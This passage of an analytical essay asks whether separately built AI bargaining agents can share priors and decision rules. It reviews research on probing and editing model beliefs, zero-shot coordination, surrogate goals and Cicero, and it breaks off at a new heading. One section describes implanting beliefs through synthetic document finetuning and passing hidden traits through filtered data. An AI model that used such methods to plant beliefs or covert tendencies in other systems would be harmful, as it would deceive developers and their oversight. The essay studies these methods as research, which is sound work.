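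A network may also encode a belief without using it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, tested for this in a task where a user has private preferences about a flight's departure time, length, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. An ideal Bayesian assistant would start with a prior over the possible preferences and update it after each round.

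The researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its reasonable early mistakes, and the other on the flights users actually preferred. The training was otherwise the same.

| | Trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations | Trained on users' true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideal assistant | 84% | 69% |
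| Agreement if a program calculates the choice from the network's beliefs | 86% | 78% |
| Success at changing recommendations by changing beliefs (chance is about 50%) | 77% | 52% |

The network's beliefs were read with simple probes, trained to predict the ideal assistant's probabilities from the network's activity. The beliefs became readable in the middle layers of both versions, and the probes were more accurate in the version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations. The beliefs were also stable in some respects. Reordering the evidence made no significant difference to the recommendations, and more random user choices lowered accuracy, as they should. But all the prompts had the same format, so this doesn't show that the beliefs would stay stable if the wording or topic changed.

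To change a belief, the researchers averaged the network's activity over 500 examples in which the ideal assistant was confident of that belief, for example that the user cared about price. They then blended this average into the activity for a new user. In the version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations, the advice usually changed when the new belief implied different advice and otherwise stayed the same. Blending in a random pattern of the same size had hardly any effect.

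The edit had to cover eight successive layers and 33 positions in the text, because changing one position in one layer had no effect. The researchers could still read the belief in the highest layers, but changing it there didn't affect the recommendations. They could shift the network's belief towards the user liking or disliking a feature, which is much less precise than changing a probability from 0.05 to 0.3. They also needed an ideal assistant to label their examples. Developers have no agreed ideal for judging a rival's threats, and a rival, unlike the user in this task, may be trying to mislead.

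### What a capable agent's choices must reveal

A mathematical result gives another reason to expect capable agents to have beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that if an agent performs close enough to optimally on many different goals, including goals that take several steps, its policy must contain an accurate model of its environment. This model consists of the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action.

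An observer can recover those probabilities by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose an action succeeds with an unknown probability, and the agent can try it 100 times. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals, seeing at most k successes or seeing more than k, and arranges for the agent's first move to reveal its choice. If the action succeeds 30 percent of the time, a competent agent will switch from the second goal to the first when k passes about 30. The error in such estimates falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals, so quadrupling the depth roughly halves the error.

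Like Wald's and Savage's theorems, the theorem supports inferring beliefs from behaviour, but it doesn't locate the model in the network. It goes further than they do because the inferred model has to be accurate. If two agents both perform well enough in the same environment, their models must both be close to the truth and therefore to each other, so their developers wouldn't need to agree on those beliefs.

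But the assumptions leave out much of what makes threats dangerous. The original theorem requires a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, so there is no private information to have a prior about. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, but a company bankrupted by a lawsuit may never recover. The environment must also follow fixed probabilities, but a rival that learns and changes its strategy doesn't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything and to less general agents. But an agent still has to perform well on the relevant goals, and one with little practice at handling threats may not.

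### Plans and decision rules

The evidence on decision rules is thinner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Nobody had programmed the network to search through possible moves. For each square, the researchers trained probes to read from the network's activity the direction from which the player would step onto it and the direction in which the player would push a box off it. The probes could show a planned route before the player followed it. By writing a different route into the network's activity, the researchers could change where the player went.

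Giving the network extra time to compute before it moved also improved its play, as expected if it was planning. So training can produce a planning procedure that nobody wrote down, and researchers can partly read and alter the plans it makes. But Sokoban has only one player, so the network had no reason to learn a standard for an acceptable deal, a welfare function or a response to broken promises.

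In the flight experiment, the version of the network trained on users' true choices agreed with the ideal assistant 69 percent of the time, but an ordinary program using the same network's beliefs agreed 78 percent of the time. The network seems to have encoded useful beliefs that it didn't fully act on. The other version did almost as well as the program using its beliefs, so its choices were close to those that maximise expected utility given those beliefs. When Tsvilodub and colleagues transferred beliefs from this version to the weaker one, the weaker version's score on the editing test rose from 52 to 61 percent, still well below 77. Developers who managed to give two networks the same beliefs could therefore still get different decisions.

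The rule in that experiment is about serving one user and doesn't settle how to divide gains between rivals. Smolin and Wilder tested an equally limited rule by telling models how likely something had to be before the models should act. Of the three models they examined closely, the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, came nearest to following the instruction, and smaller models often didn't follow it. This shows that a written threshold can guide a capable model, but it doesn't show which threshold the model would choose for itself in a dispute.

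To study the decision theories of trained networks, researchers mostly have to rely on language models' answers to questions. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) provides a set of questions for this purpose. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. An open box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the choice can't change what is already in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed one, since people who do that almost always find the million.

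Some of their questions have uncontroversial answers and test whether a model understands such problems. Others ask what one should do, which decision theorists dispute. Attitudes varied considerably between models, and the more capable ones tended to favour evidential decision theory. A model's attitudes were also fairly consistent across different types of question, so they may be more than a reaction to one wording.

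These problems concern other agents, because the right choice depends on how a predictor or a similar agent reasons. The variation between models supports the worry that separately built agents will differ. But a model's opinion about a famous puzzle may come from philosophy texts in the training data and have little influence on how the model negotiates. Sinishaw and colleagues' newer games with copies test choices more directly, although a habit of cooperating would also explain the results.

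Training can also affect an agent's decision theory. Oesterheld showed in 2017 that if an agent tries to maximise an overseer's approval, its behaviour can reflect the overseer's decision theory as well as its own. Suppose the overseer scores each proposed action by its expected consequences. An overseer who treats a choice to cooperate as evidence that a similar agent will cooperate may score cooperation higher than one who counts only what the action causes. Two developers might therefore describe their training in the same words and still reward different choices.

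### What remains of "no explicit prior"

Training can lead networks to encode beliefs about hidden facts, and the flight model used a belief about another party's preferences when it made recommendations. None of these experiments examined a network's internals for a probability that a rival's threat is real, so that belief could still be missing.

The best-supported claim is that developers cannot edit the prior. Researchers can push some beliefs in a chosen direction, but only in a task where they already know the right beliefs, and not precisely enough to set an agreed number.

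Whether an agent has a single prior depends on the agent and on the range of its answers one examines. A capable model's answers about one case may fit a single belief, especially within one conversation. But the same model may give incompatible probabilities in separate conversations, and the reasoning it happens to write first can change its belief about another player. Developers could therefore agree that both agents will "start from 0.05", and each agent could do so in its developer's test but not in the negotiation.

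## Agreeing on rewards, environments and algorithms

Developers who can't edit an agent's prior still choose how to train the agent. Two companies that want compatible patent negotiators could agree on some or all of these training inputs:

| Training input | What the companies might agree on |
|---|---|
| Reward | A welfare function that scores each practice negotiation |
| Environment | The disputes the agents practise on, including how often threats are real |
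| Training partners | The other agents that each agent practises with |
| Limits on policies | For example, no policy that punishes a partner for ever |
| Algorithm | The rule for adjusting the weights, and its settings |
| Data | The documents and example negotiations the agents learn from |
| Starting weights | The network that both companies begin with |

Agreeing on the environment can come close to agreeing on a prior. Suppose 15 percent of the threats in training are real, and refusing a real threat loses the agent 100. An agent that learns to minimize its average loss will pay demands below 15 and refuse demands above 15, as if it had a prior of 0.15. But the companies would have to choose the training demands carefully. If every demand in training is either 10 or 20, any prior between 0.1 and 0.2 produces the same behaviour. Two agents could then do equally well in training but respond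 differently to a demand of 15.

Torges mentions that a trained agent's prior could be determined by the other agents in its training environment and by its random starting weights. Developers could agree on both. Finding out whether the resulting agents would be compatible takes experiments, and researchers have run these mostly in games where the players want the same thing.

### Agreeing on a method but not on a policy

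Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked which learning method independent designers should agree on if their agents must work together in games nobody knows in advance. The designers may agree on the method but not on the policies it produces, and the agents can't practise together before the test. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination.

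In one game, two players each pick one of ten levers without talking. Nine levers look alike, and the players score 1 point if they both pick the same one of these. Both picking the tenth earns 0.9, and different picks earn nothing. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine because its training partner settles on it too. An agent from another training run has probably settled on a different one, so the two match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do much better if both picked the tenth lever, which is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

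Other-Play finds that lever by scrambling the partner's labels during training. A symmetry, φ, is a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine levers. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the reward that the pair can expect. Other-Play maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where the average runs over all the symmetries. Always picking the third lever now scores 0.11, because the relabelled partner picks that lever only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever still scores 0.9 because no symmetry moves it.

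*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) introduced a harder test. Players in the card game Hanabi see each other's cards but not their own. They score up to 25 points by playing the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. They can give a limited number of hints about the colour or number of a partner's cards, and trained agents attach private meanings to these hints. Hu and colleagues found one agent that hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". These conventions are implicit in the agents' networks, in much the same way as Torges's decision rules.

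Swapping two colours doesn't change Hanabi, so Other-Play can use the colours as its symmetries. The scores for two players, including those for a later method called off-belief learning, were:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
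| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

The extra task, predicting whether a card was playable, helped more than Other-Play did on its own. But researchers designed the task for Hanabi, and it has no obvious counterpart in a negotiation.

Other-Play doesn't remove every private convention. One agent trained with it used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours can't disrupt this convention, because it treats them all alike. Designers also have to give the method a list of the game's symmetries, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding them is computationally hard. It isn't clear what the symmetries of a patent dispute would be.

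### Agreeing on how to read a partner's moves

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, tackled private conventions more directly. During training, each agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen them. It expects both players to follow the new policy, π₁, from then on. The agent therefore values its position, after observing a history h, at

Σ P(s | h, π₀) V(s, π₁),

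where the sum runs over every situation s that it might be in, and V(s, π₁) is the reward it can expect from there if everyone follows π₁.

If π₀ picks moves at random, players can't infer what a partner knows from its choice of moves. In the cat-and-dog game, the guesser who sees the light on still thinks a cat and a dog equally likely. Guessing would earn 0 points on average, so the guesser takes the 0.5 points for not guessing. The other player can therefore expect 0.5 points from using the light. Ending the game would earn it 1 point, but removing the wall guarantees 5, so it removes the wall. Agents from separate runs all reached this solution, whereas self-play agents won 10 points with about half of their partners and lost 10 with the rest.

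Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀, the method has only one solution if the players take turns and choose with a little randomness. Designers can then repeat the process, with π₁ as the new π₀. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner gave a hint for the reasons a level 1 agent would have had, and so on. Repeating the process improved the Hanabi agents' self-play score from 20.92 to 24.10 without losing much in cross-play. Level 4 agents also averaged 21.78 with an agent that relied on colour hints and was trained by a different method, while Other-Play agents averaged 4.05 with it.

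This method weakens Torges's claim. The choice of π₀ determines what an agent infers from its partner's behaviour. Designers can write π₀ down and agree on it before training, so they don't have to find it in the network. In the patent dispute, if π₀ were random, Target would learn nothing from the other company's hiring of trial lawyers. Its probability that the threat was real would stay at 0.05 instead of rising to almost 0.1, and a Threatener trained in the same way would expect that. But the initial 0.05 would still have to come from the training environment.

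However, Hu and colleagues leave games with conflicting interests to future work, and in those games ignoring a rival's moves means ignoring real evidence. The method also has trouble with situations that are rare in training, as serious threats probably would be. In the cat-and-dog game, the higher levels began to differ between runs because some situations hardly ever came up and small errors grew from level to level. If players move simultaneously, the designers also have to agree on an artificial order of moves, which may change the resulting policy.

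### Ties between equally good policies

An agreed method can have several best answers. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game of two levers and two rounds. In each round, the two players gain 1 point if they pick the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. Each player sees the other's first pick before the second round.

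The two agents have to pick at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan earns 0.5 points on average, so Other-Play rates the two plans equally, and separate runs learned different ones. When an agent that repeats meets one that switches, they always fail in the second round after succeeding in the first, and average −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this may explain the gap of about 8 points between self-play and cross-play scores for SAD with Other-Play in Hanabi.

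Treutlein and colleagues solved the problem with an agreed tie-breaker. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores them using a neural network with agreed random weights, and deploys the policy with the highest score. They proved that an idealised version of this method is the best solution to the problem as they had formalised it, but they were dissatisfied with it. Zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without arbitrary agreements, and the choice of random weights is highly arbitrary. They proposed that designers should share only high-level ideas, with no common code, parameters or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

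Two companies don't have to accept that restriction. If they can meet to agree on an algorithm, they can also agree on an arbitrary tie-breaker, just as countries agree on a side of the road. The cost of training is a more likely obstacle. A company that could afford to train its agent only twice might get two agents that switch and none that repeats, so it couldn't use the tie-breaker to choose between the two kinds.

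### How exact an agreement has to be

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained Hanabi agents with a standard algorithm and varied only the entropy coefficient, which sets the size of the bonus agents get during training for keeping their choices diverse. After training, each agent always took the action it rated highest.

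Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 hardly changed the self-play score for pairs of agents, which went from 24.51 to 24.48, but it raised their cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45. In four-player games, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10. A company that tested its agents only with each other would have had no reason to think the setting mattered.

Forkel and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of training reaches the same policy from any starting point. The proof covers exact training of policies stored as tables. An earlier version also covered training with noisy steps, but the researchers withdrew that part after finding a mistake in it.

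The bonus can also make the agents play badly. In a version of the cat-and-dog game with an 8-point penalty for removing the wall, a bonus large enough to make separate runs compatible also made the agents settle for 1 point when they could have had 2 by removing it. In Yokai, another cooperative game, separate runs became compatible only when the bonus was set so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

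Limits on the policies also have unpredictable effects. Forkel and colleagues' agents needed a much larger bonus to become compatible if they could remember only their latest observation, perhaps because they had to rely on more specialised signals. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments with Other-Play, the simplest networks had nearly perfect cross-play scores, and more complicated ones did worse.

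In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested whether differences in programming would undermine an agreed method. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, trained each version eight times, and discarded the 11 versions that played badly even with their own partners. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 with agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions, not a significant difference. This result is encouraging, but a single team wrote all the versions for one game, and two rival companies would probably interpret a written agreement more freely.

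K-level reasoning, in which each new agent learns to play well with the agent one level below it, has produced very different results depending on how it was implemented. Hu and colleagues tried it in Hanabi in 2020 and never scored more than about 2.5 in cross-play. Cui and colleagues got competitive scores by training all the levels at the same time. Designers who had agreed only to "use k-level reasoning" could have built either kind of agent.

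### Equal inputs and unequal agents

If two companies shared every input, down to the order of the data and the random seeds, they would get nearly identical networks. But each company wants an agent that represents its own interests, so some inputs will have to differ, and even small differences can matter.

In 2019, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began with the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small added layer. Their accuracy on ordinary test questions ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent, but on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

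In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. Training is underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on the usual tests. The researchers found examples in image recognition, medicine and language. For instance, networks equally good at detecting eye disease differed in how well they handled pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

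Training may fail to teach a negotiating agent how to respond to threats. Suppose that one practice negotiation in 10,000 contains a serious threat, and that a bad response lowers the agent's score by 100 points. Responding badly then lowers the average score by only 0.01 points per negotiation, so training is unlikely to correct the problem and an ordinary test is unlikely to detect it. The companies could reduce the problem by agreeing to practise threats far more often than they expect to meet them. However, if they also increased the share of those threats that are real rather than bluffs, they would teach the agents a different prior.

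Larger networks may vary less between training runs. In 2025, Oskar van der Wal and colleagues compared ten training runs for each of five sizes of language model. Most runs developed very similarly, with a few outliers. Their largest model had 410 million weights, which is small by current standards, and they measured language skills, not behaviour towards rivals.

Current models still vary in the conventions they choose. Hayler and colleagues asked several leading models to write programs that play both sides of simple cooperative games, then paired one side of one program with the other side of another. Even when the same model had written both programs from the same prompt, they scored clearly lower together than each did with itself. Across the models, some programs used "light on" for the cat because of alphabetical order. Others coded off and on as 0 and 1, so they used "light off"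 for the cat. A program that put the German words in alphabetical order would start with the dog, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

Even agents with identical weights don't necessarily share a convention. In the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time, but only about 5 percent of the time when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was a copy of itself. It turned the light on instead, whichever animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information about the animal.

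### Beliefs from training data

Developers could also try to give their agents a belief through synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes many articles, reports and other texts consistent with a chosen claim, and developers train the agents on them. In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models believe claims implanted this way. They checked whether a model used the claim in related reasoning, such as rough estimates several steps removed from it, and whether it kept to the claim when challenged or asked to examine its own beliefs. They also used probes to compare the model's internal activity for implanted claims with its activity for things it had learned normally.

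The method often produced beliefs that behaved much like ordinary knowledge. Putting the claim in the prompt or editing the weights directly worked much less well. But the implanted beliefs were fragile when they contradicted basic facts about the world.

That is good news for developers who want a shared prior, because "about 15 percent of patent threats are real" doesn't contradict anything basic. But Slocum and colleagues implanted statements of fact, and an agent might learn to recite the 15 percent without acting on it. It might still pay a demand of 30, as if the figure were above 30 percent. A rival would also have a strong reason to argue the agent out of its belief during a negotiation, and would know more about the dispute than someone running a general test.

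The effect of training data can depend on the network that learns from it. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 in their work on what they call subliminal learning. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then filtered out anything else and trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect usually disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a small training step on any of the first model's outputs can't move a second model with the same starting weights further from the first.

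Two companies that share starting weights have to be careful about sharing data. If one company's model wrote the practice negotiations, it might pass on a tendency to hold out for more, and nobody reading the negotiations would notice. The companies could avoid this by starting from different weights, but they would then have less reason to expect the same documents to produce the same beliefs.

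### When developers want different inputs

The players in the zero-shot experiments always share one reward. Treutlein and colleagues mention that players in other games may prefer different equilibria. They treat this as an additional difficulty, but it is the main difficulty for two companies in a patent dispute.

An agreed welfare function can turn a bargaining problem into a cooperative one. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, two agents rewarded with the total payoff would both prefer Bach. In the symmetric version, both concerts have the same total, and separately trained agents that treat the concerts alike can't choose the same one more than half the time in a single round unless they can both see the same coin toss. A welfare function therefore helps the agents coordinate most in the asymmetric game, where the developers also have the most reason to disagree about which one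 to use. Maximizing the total gives Agent 1's developer 4 and Agent 2's developer 1, while maximizing the smaller payoff gives each of them 2.

The companies would have similar disagreements over other inputs. As with a shared prior, a company that expects to receive threats wants few of the threats in training to be real. Practice partners that give in easily teach an agent to demand more, so each company would like its own agent to train with such partners and the other company's agent to train with stubborn ones.

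Torges argues that developers may still find agreement easier than their agents would, because they know less about who will gain. Suppose each developer thinks its agent is equally likely to end up in either role. Rewarding the total gives each developer (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average, and rewarding the smaller payoff gives each 2, so both prefer the total. Agreement is harder if the developers can already guess their roles. For example, a company with thousands of patents knows it will usually be the one making demands.

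Torges also expects an agreement on compatible features to be largely self-enforcing, since a developer that departs from it risks a conflict that hurts both sides. That holds for agreeing on which side of the road to drive on, but either developer could gain by secretly breaking an agreement to train flexible agents. It could keep to the agreed algorithm, environment and data and still give its own payoff a little more weight in the reward.

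## Writing the prior or the rule down: modules, prompts and model specifications

Most of today's AI agents are language models, which developers can instruct in ordinary words. A company can write "assume that 5 percent of patent threats are real" or "accept any fair split" in its agent's system prompt, the instructions the agent receives before each conversation. It can also give the agent a short program that contains the number or the rule. Anyone can read and change this text, and two companies can use the same one. This is a serious objection to the claims that a learned agent has no explicit prior or decision rule (step 2) and that developers therefore can't agree on one (step 3).

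But a written prior is explicit in the argument's sense only if changing the text has a predictable effect. The network still has to interpret the text, and two networks may interpret it differently.

### A sentence about fairness

Suppose two companies both tell their agents to "accept any fair split". The agents sincerely try to follow this instruction in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, where coordinating on Bach gives one player 4 and the other 1, and coordinating on Stravinsky gives them 2 each.

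If Agent 1 takes "fair" to mean the largest total and Agent 2 takes it to mean the most equal payoffs, they go to different concerts. "Split" is also unclear, because the agents can't divide a concert. A coin toss would give them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, but an agent that associates splits with sums of money might not consider tossing a coin.

The word "any" seems to help, since it suggests that an agent should accept either concert if there is a reasonable case for it. If Agent 1 speaks first and proposes Bach, Agent 2 accepts. But the instruction doesn't cover what to propose. If the agents propose at the same time, Agent 1 proposes Bach, Agent 2 proposes Stravinsky, each accepts the other's proposal, and they go to different concerts again. A stubborn partner could also take advantage of an agent that follows the instruction. Torges considers agents that accept every Pareto-optimal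 agreement too exploitable for developers to want.

The companies could write a longer clause: "If the two sides propose different Pareto-optimal options, toss a coin that both can see and carry out the winning proposal." This would settle the concert game, but not every dispute is like it. If the companies are dividing $100, every division that uses up the whole sum is Pareto-optimal. Each agent would therefore do best to propose keeping all of it, and the coin toss would give one company everything. Because a rule that works well in one game can work badly in another, the companies would need either a clause for each kind of dispute or agents that reliably understood the clause's purpose.

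When rules are easy to write, tough rules are easy to write too. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. A person often gains by delegating to an agent that is less desperate for a deal. But if two companies both tell their agents to refuse any share below 60 percent, the agents never agree, even though both rules are explicit. Hadfield and Koh warn that choosing preferences freely could lead to a race to the bottom.

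### Priors in prompts

A model that receives a prior in its prompt still has to update it and act on it. Filbry and colleagues found that recent models updated almost perfectly when they had room to reason and were given the exact odds of each piece of evidence. But in a negotiation, nobody gives the model the odds that a bluffer would make a particular offer.

The experiment in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* gave all the players the same prior. Three players traded coloured chips. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. The players knew this range but not one another's values.

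Some of the players were programs that used the prior exactly as written. Each program assumed that the others would accept any trade that left them better off, and it made the offer with the highest expected gain. It then ruled out any values that didn't fit the responses. For example, if a player refuses to give up a blue chip for a green one, blue must be worth at least $0.50 to that player. This narrows blue's possible value to between $0.50 and $1.00 and raises its expected value from $0.55 to $0.75.

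Groups of these programs achieved 74 to 80 percent of the largest possible joint gain, depending on the number of colours. The language models in the study, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, could reach about 62 percent in the three-colour game. They made cautious offers that left more for the other players, while the programs made aggressive offers that other players often refused.

So a shared prior didn't make the agents bargain alike. But the programs also had a different decision rule, so the results don't show whether the language models ignored the prior or used it and then chose to be generous. A better test would change the range in the prompt and check whether the models' offers changed as Bayes' rule requires. The researchers never put programs and language models in the same group, so they didn't test whether the two kinds of agent would clash.

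The same paper describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly. Companies that each wrote their own prompts might therefore end up with very different agents, and a shared text would remove at least that source of variation.

A shared text should contain numbers, because words don't fix how strong a prior is. Huang (2025), in *LLM-Prior*, asked a Gemini model to turn descriptions of a coin into exact probability distributions. For a description that expressed quite confident belief that the coin was fair, the model returned Beta(5, 5), which carries about as much weight as having already seen five heads and five tails. After 8 more heads and 2 more tails, the most likely value for the chance of heads is 0.67. If another model turned the same words into a prior worth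 fifty heads and fifty tails, that value would be 0.53 after the same ten flips.

### Rules in prompts

Developers can also write a rule that refers to whatever their agent already does, without knowing what that is. A surrogate goal is one such rule. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a company leaves a market. The company tells its agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 of its own money as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the company loses nothing.

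For this to work, an agent that gives in to 30 percent of ordinary threats must also give in to 30 percent of the matching threats to burn money. Its rule for ordinary threats can remain implicit. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested how precisely language models could follow such an instruction. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, a threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. They sampled each model's response 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

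The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another fine-tuned the model on examples of the right responses. A three-step method used separate requests to the model. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then translated any such threat into the ordinary threat. In the last request, it was given only the translation and made a decision. A variant of this method used a model specially trained to translate.

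Fine-tuning and the three-step method both matched the models' usual responses closely, and the plain prompt did much worse. The plain prompt also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, which it was supposed to leave alone. When there was no threat but money would burn for some other reason unless the model prevented it, the plain prompt changed the models' choices by a little over 5 percent if they reasoned first and by more than 10 percent if they answered at once, compared with between 1 and 5 percent for the three-step method.

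Oesterheld and colleagues had expected two problems with using a prompt. A model told that the threat is only to burn money may refuse to give in because there is no real harm to its user. A discussion of surrogate goals in the prompt may also lead the model to answer in the style of a game theory text. In the three-step method, the prompt does not include that discussion when the model decides.

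In preliminary tests, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. The researchers had to write more elaborate instructions to get varied and sensible behaviour. This supports the worry that separately trained models have different decision rules that nobody chose.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and models from Anthropic's Claude 3 family, all several generations old. Newer models may follow a plain prompt better, but they would still have to decide what counts as a threat and which ordinary threat it corresponds to. The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. If a company could respond to the advertisements with its own campaign, it isn't clear what the matching response to burnt money would be.

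Two developers could easily adopt the same surrogate goal, and one could also adopt it alone, since the goal doesn't hurt the rival. But if the rival doesn't believe that the agent cares about the burnt money, it will go back to threatening advertisements.

### Bargaining modules

The three-step method puts part of the rule in ordinary code, which controls what input the model gets and when. Torges goes further and suggests shared bargaining modules, where developers with otherwise different systems would all use the same component for negotiations. He adds that they might do this without an agreement if an outside company sold a module that performed better than any they could build themselves.

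Developers could write a prior and a decision rule, such as maximising the product of both sides' gains, into a bargaining module. The rest of the agent would still decide when to use the module, what information to give it and whether to follow its answer. An agent that treated a patent demand as a legal question might never call the module. An agent that did call it would have to supply its own estimates of what each deal is worth, which might differ from the other agent's.

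Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, combines written and learned parts. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A planning program chose Cicero's moves and the moves it would try to get its partners to make. A language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 games against people in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game.

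The planner balanced winning against playing as people do. In its basic form, it gave each possible move *a* a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(V(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is how likely a human player would be to make the move and V(a) is how well the move is expected to turn out. The number λ sets how closely to follow human play. Programmers wrote the formula and chose λ, but trained networks supplied τ and V.

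Suppose keeping a promise is worth 1 to a player, breaking it is worth 2, and λ is 1. If one developer's network predicts that people would keep the promise 80 percent of the time, an agent using the formula keeps it about 60 percent of the time. If another developer's network, trained on games between less trusting players, predicts 50 percent, an agent using the same formula keeps it about 27 percent of the time. The developers could therefore agree on every written part of the planner and still deploy agents that differ in whether they usually keep the promise.

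In 2022, Meta's researchers also built a program for a version of Diplomacy without conversation that had something very close to a written common prior. It treated each value of λ as a type of player and assumed that all players knew the probability of each type. A programmer could read and change those probabilities, so step 2 is false for that part of the system. But each type's behaviour also depended on the network that predicted human moves, so two developers with different networks could enter the same probabilities and be specifying different behaviour.

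### Combining two agents' models

Developers could try to resolve differences in their agents' estimates by having the agents produce shared ones. Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, proposes that each agent report its model of the situation, including the available actions and what each outcome would be worth. An agreed method combines the reports, and an agreed rule picks an outcome. If the agents have private information, they also settle on a common prior. The models don't have to be explicit at the start, because tools for interpreting networks might extract them from a trained policy.

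Clifton's example is based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Both agents follow the rule of choosing the outcome with the larger total payoff. The totals are so close that small errors in the agents' estimates determine which looks larger. In a quarter of cases, each agent concludes that the other should swerve, and they crash.

Averaging the estimates would prevent this, but it would also reward misreporting, as averaging probabilities does. To discourage lies, Clifton's agents refuse to combine reports that are too far apart. But honest agents' estimates are sometimes too far apart as well, and then the agents fall back on their original rules and may crash. Keeping the agents fairly honest therefore means accepting some failures, at least when neither can verify the other's report.

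One method in Huang's paper combines the agents' priors by raising each distribution to a power that reflects its weight, then multiplying them together. One advantage is that agents who see the same evidence get the same answer whether they combine their distributions before or after seeing it. Suppose Target's prior for the share of threats that are real is Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 0.05, and Threatener's is Beta(3, 7), with a mean of 0.3. With equal weights, the method averages the numbers in the brackets and gives Beta(2, 13), with a mean of about 0.13. Target would pay, since it does so whenever the probability that a threat is real is above 0.1.

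But if Target reports Beta(1, 99), the result is Beta(2, 53), whose mean is below 0.04, and Target refuses. Agents can gain by exaggerating their certainty as well as by misreporting the probability.

In Clifton's scheme, developers can agree in writing on how to combine reports and how to choose an outcome, but the networks still produce the models they report and decide how far to distort them. Clifton acknowledges that developers would have to coordinate to train their agents this way and would face the same problems of choosing a prior and an equilibrium. A shared model can also be wrong. For example, if two states' agents both underestimated the risk of false alarms, they might agree to put nuclear weapons on sensitive triggers.

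### Programs that read each other

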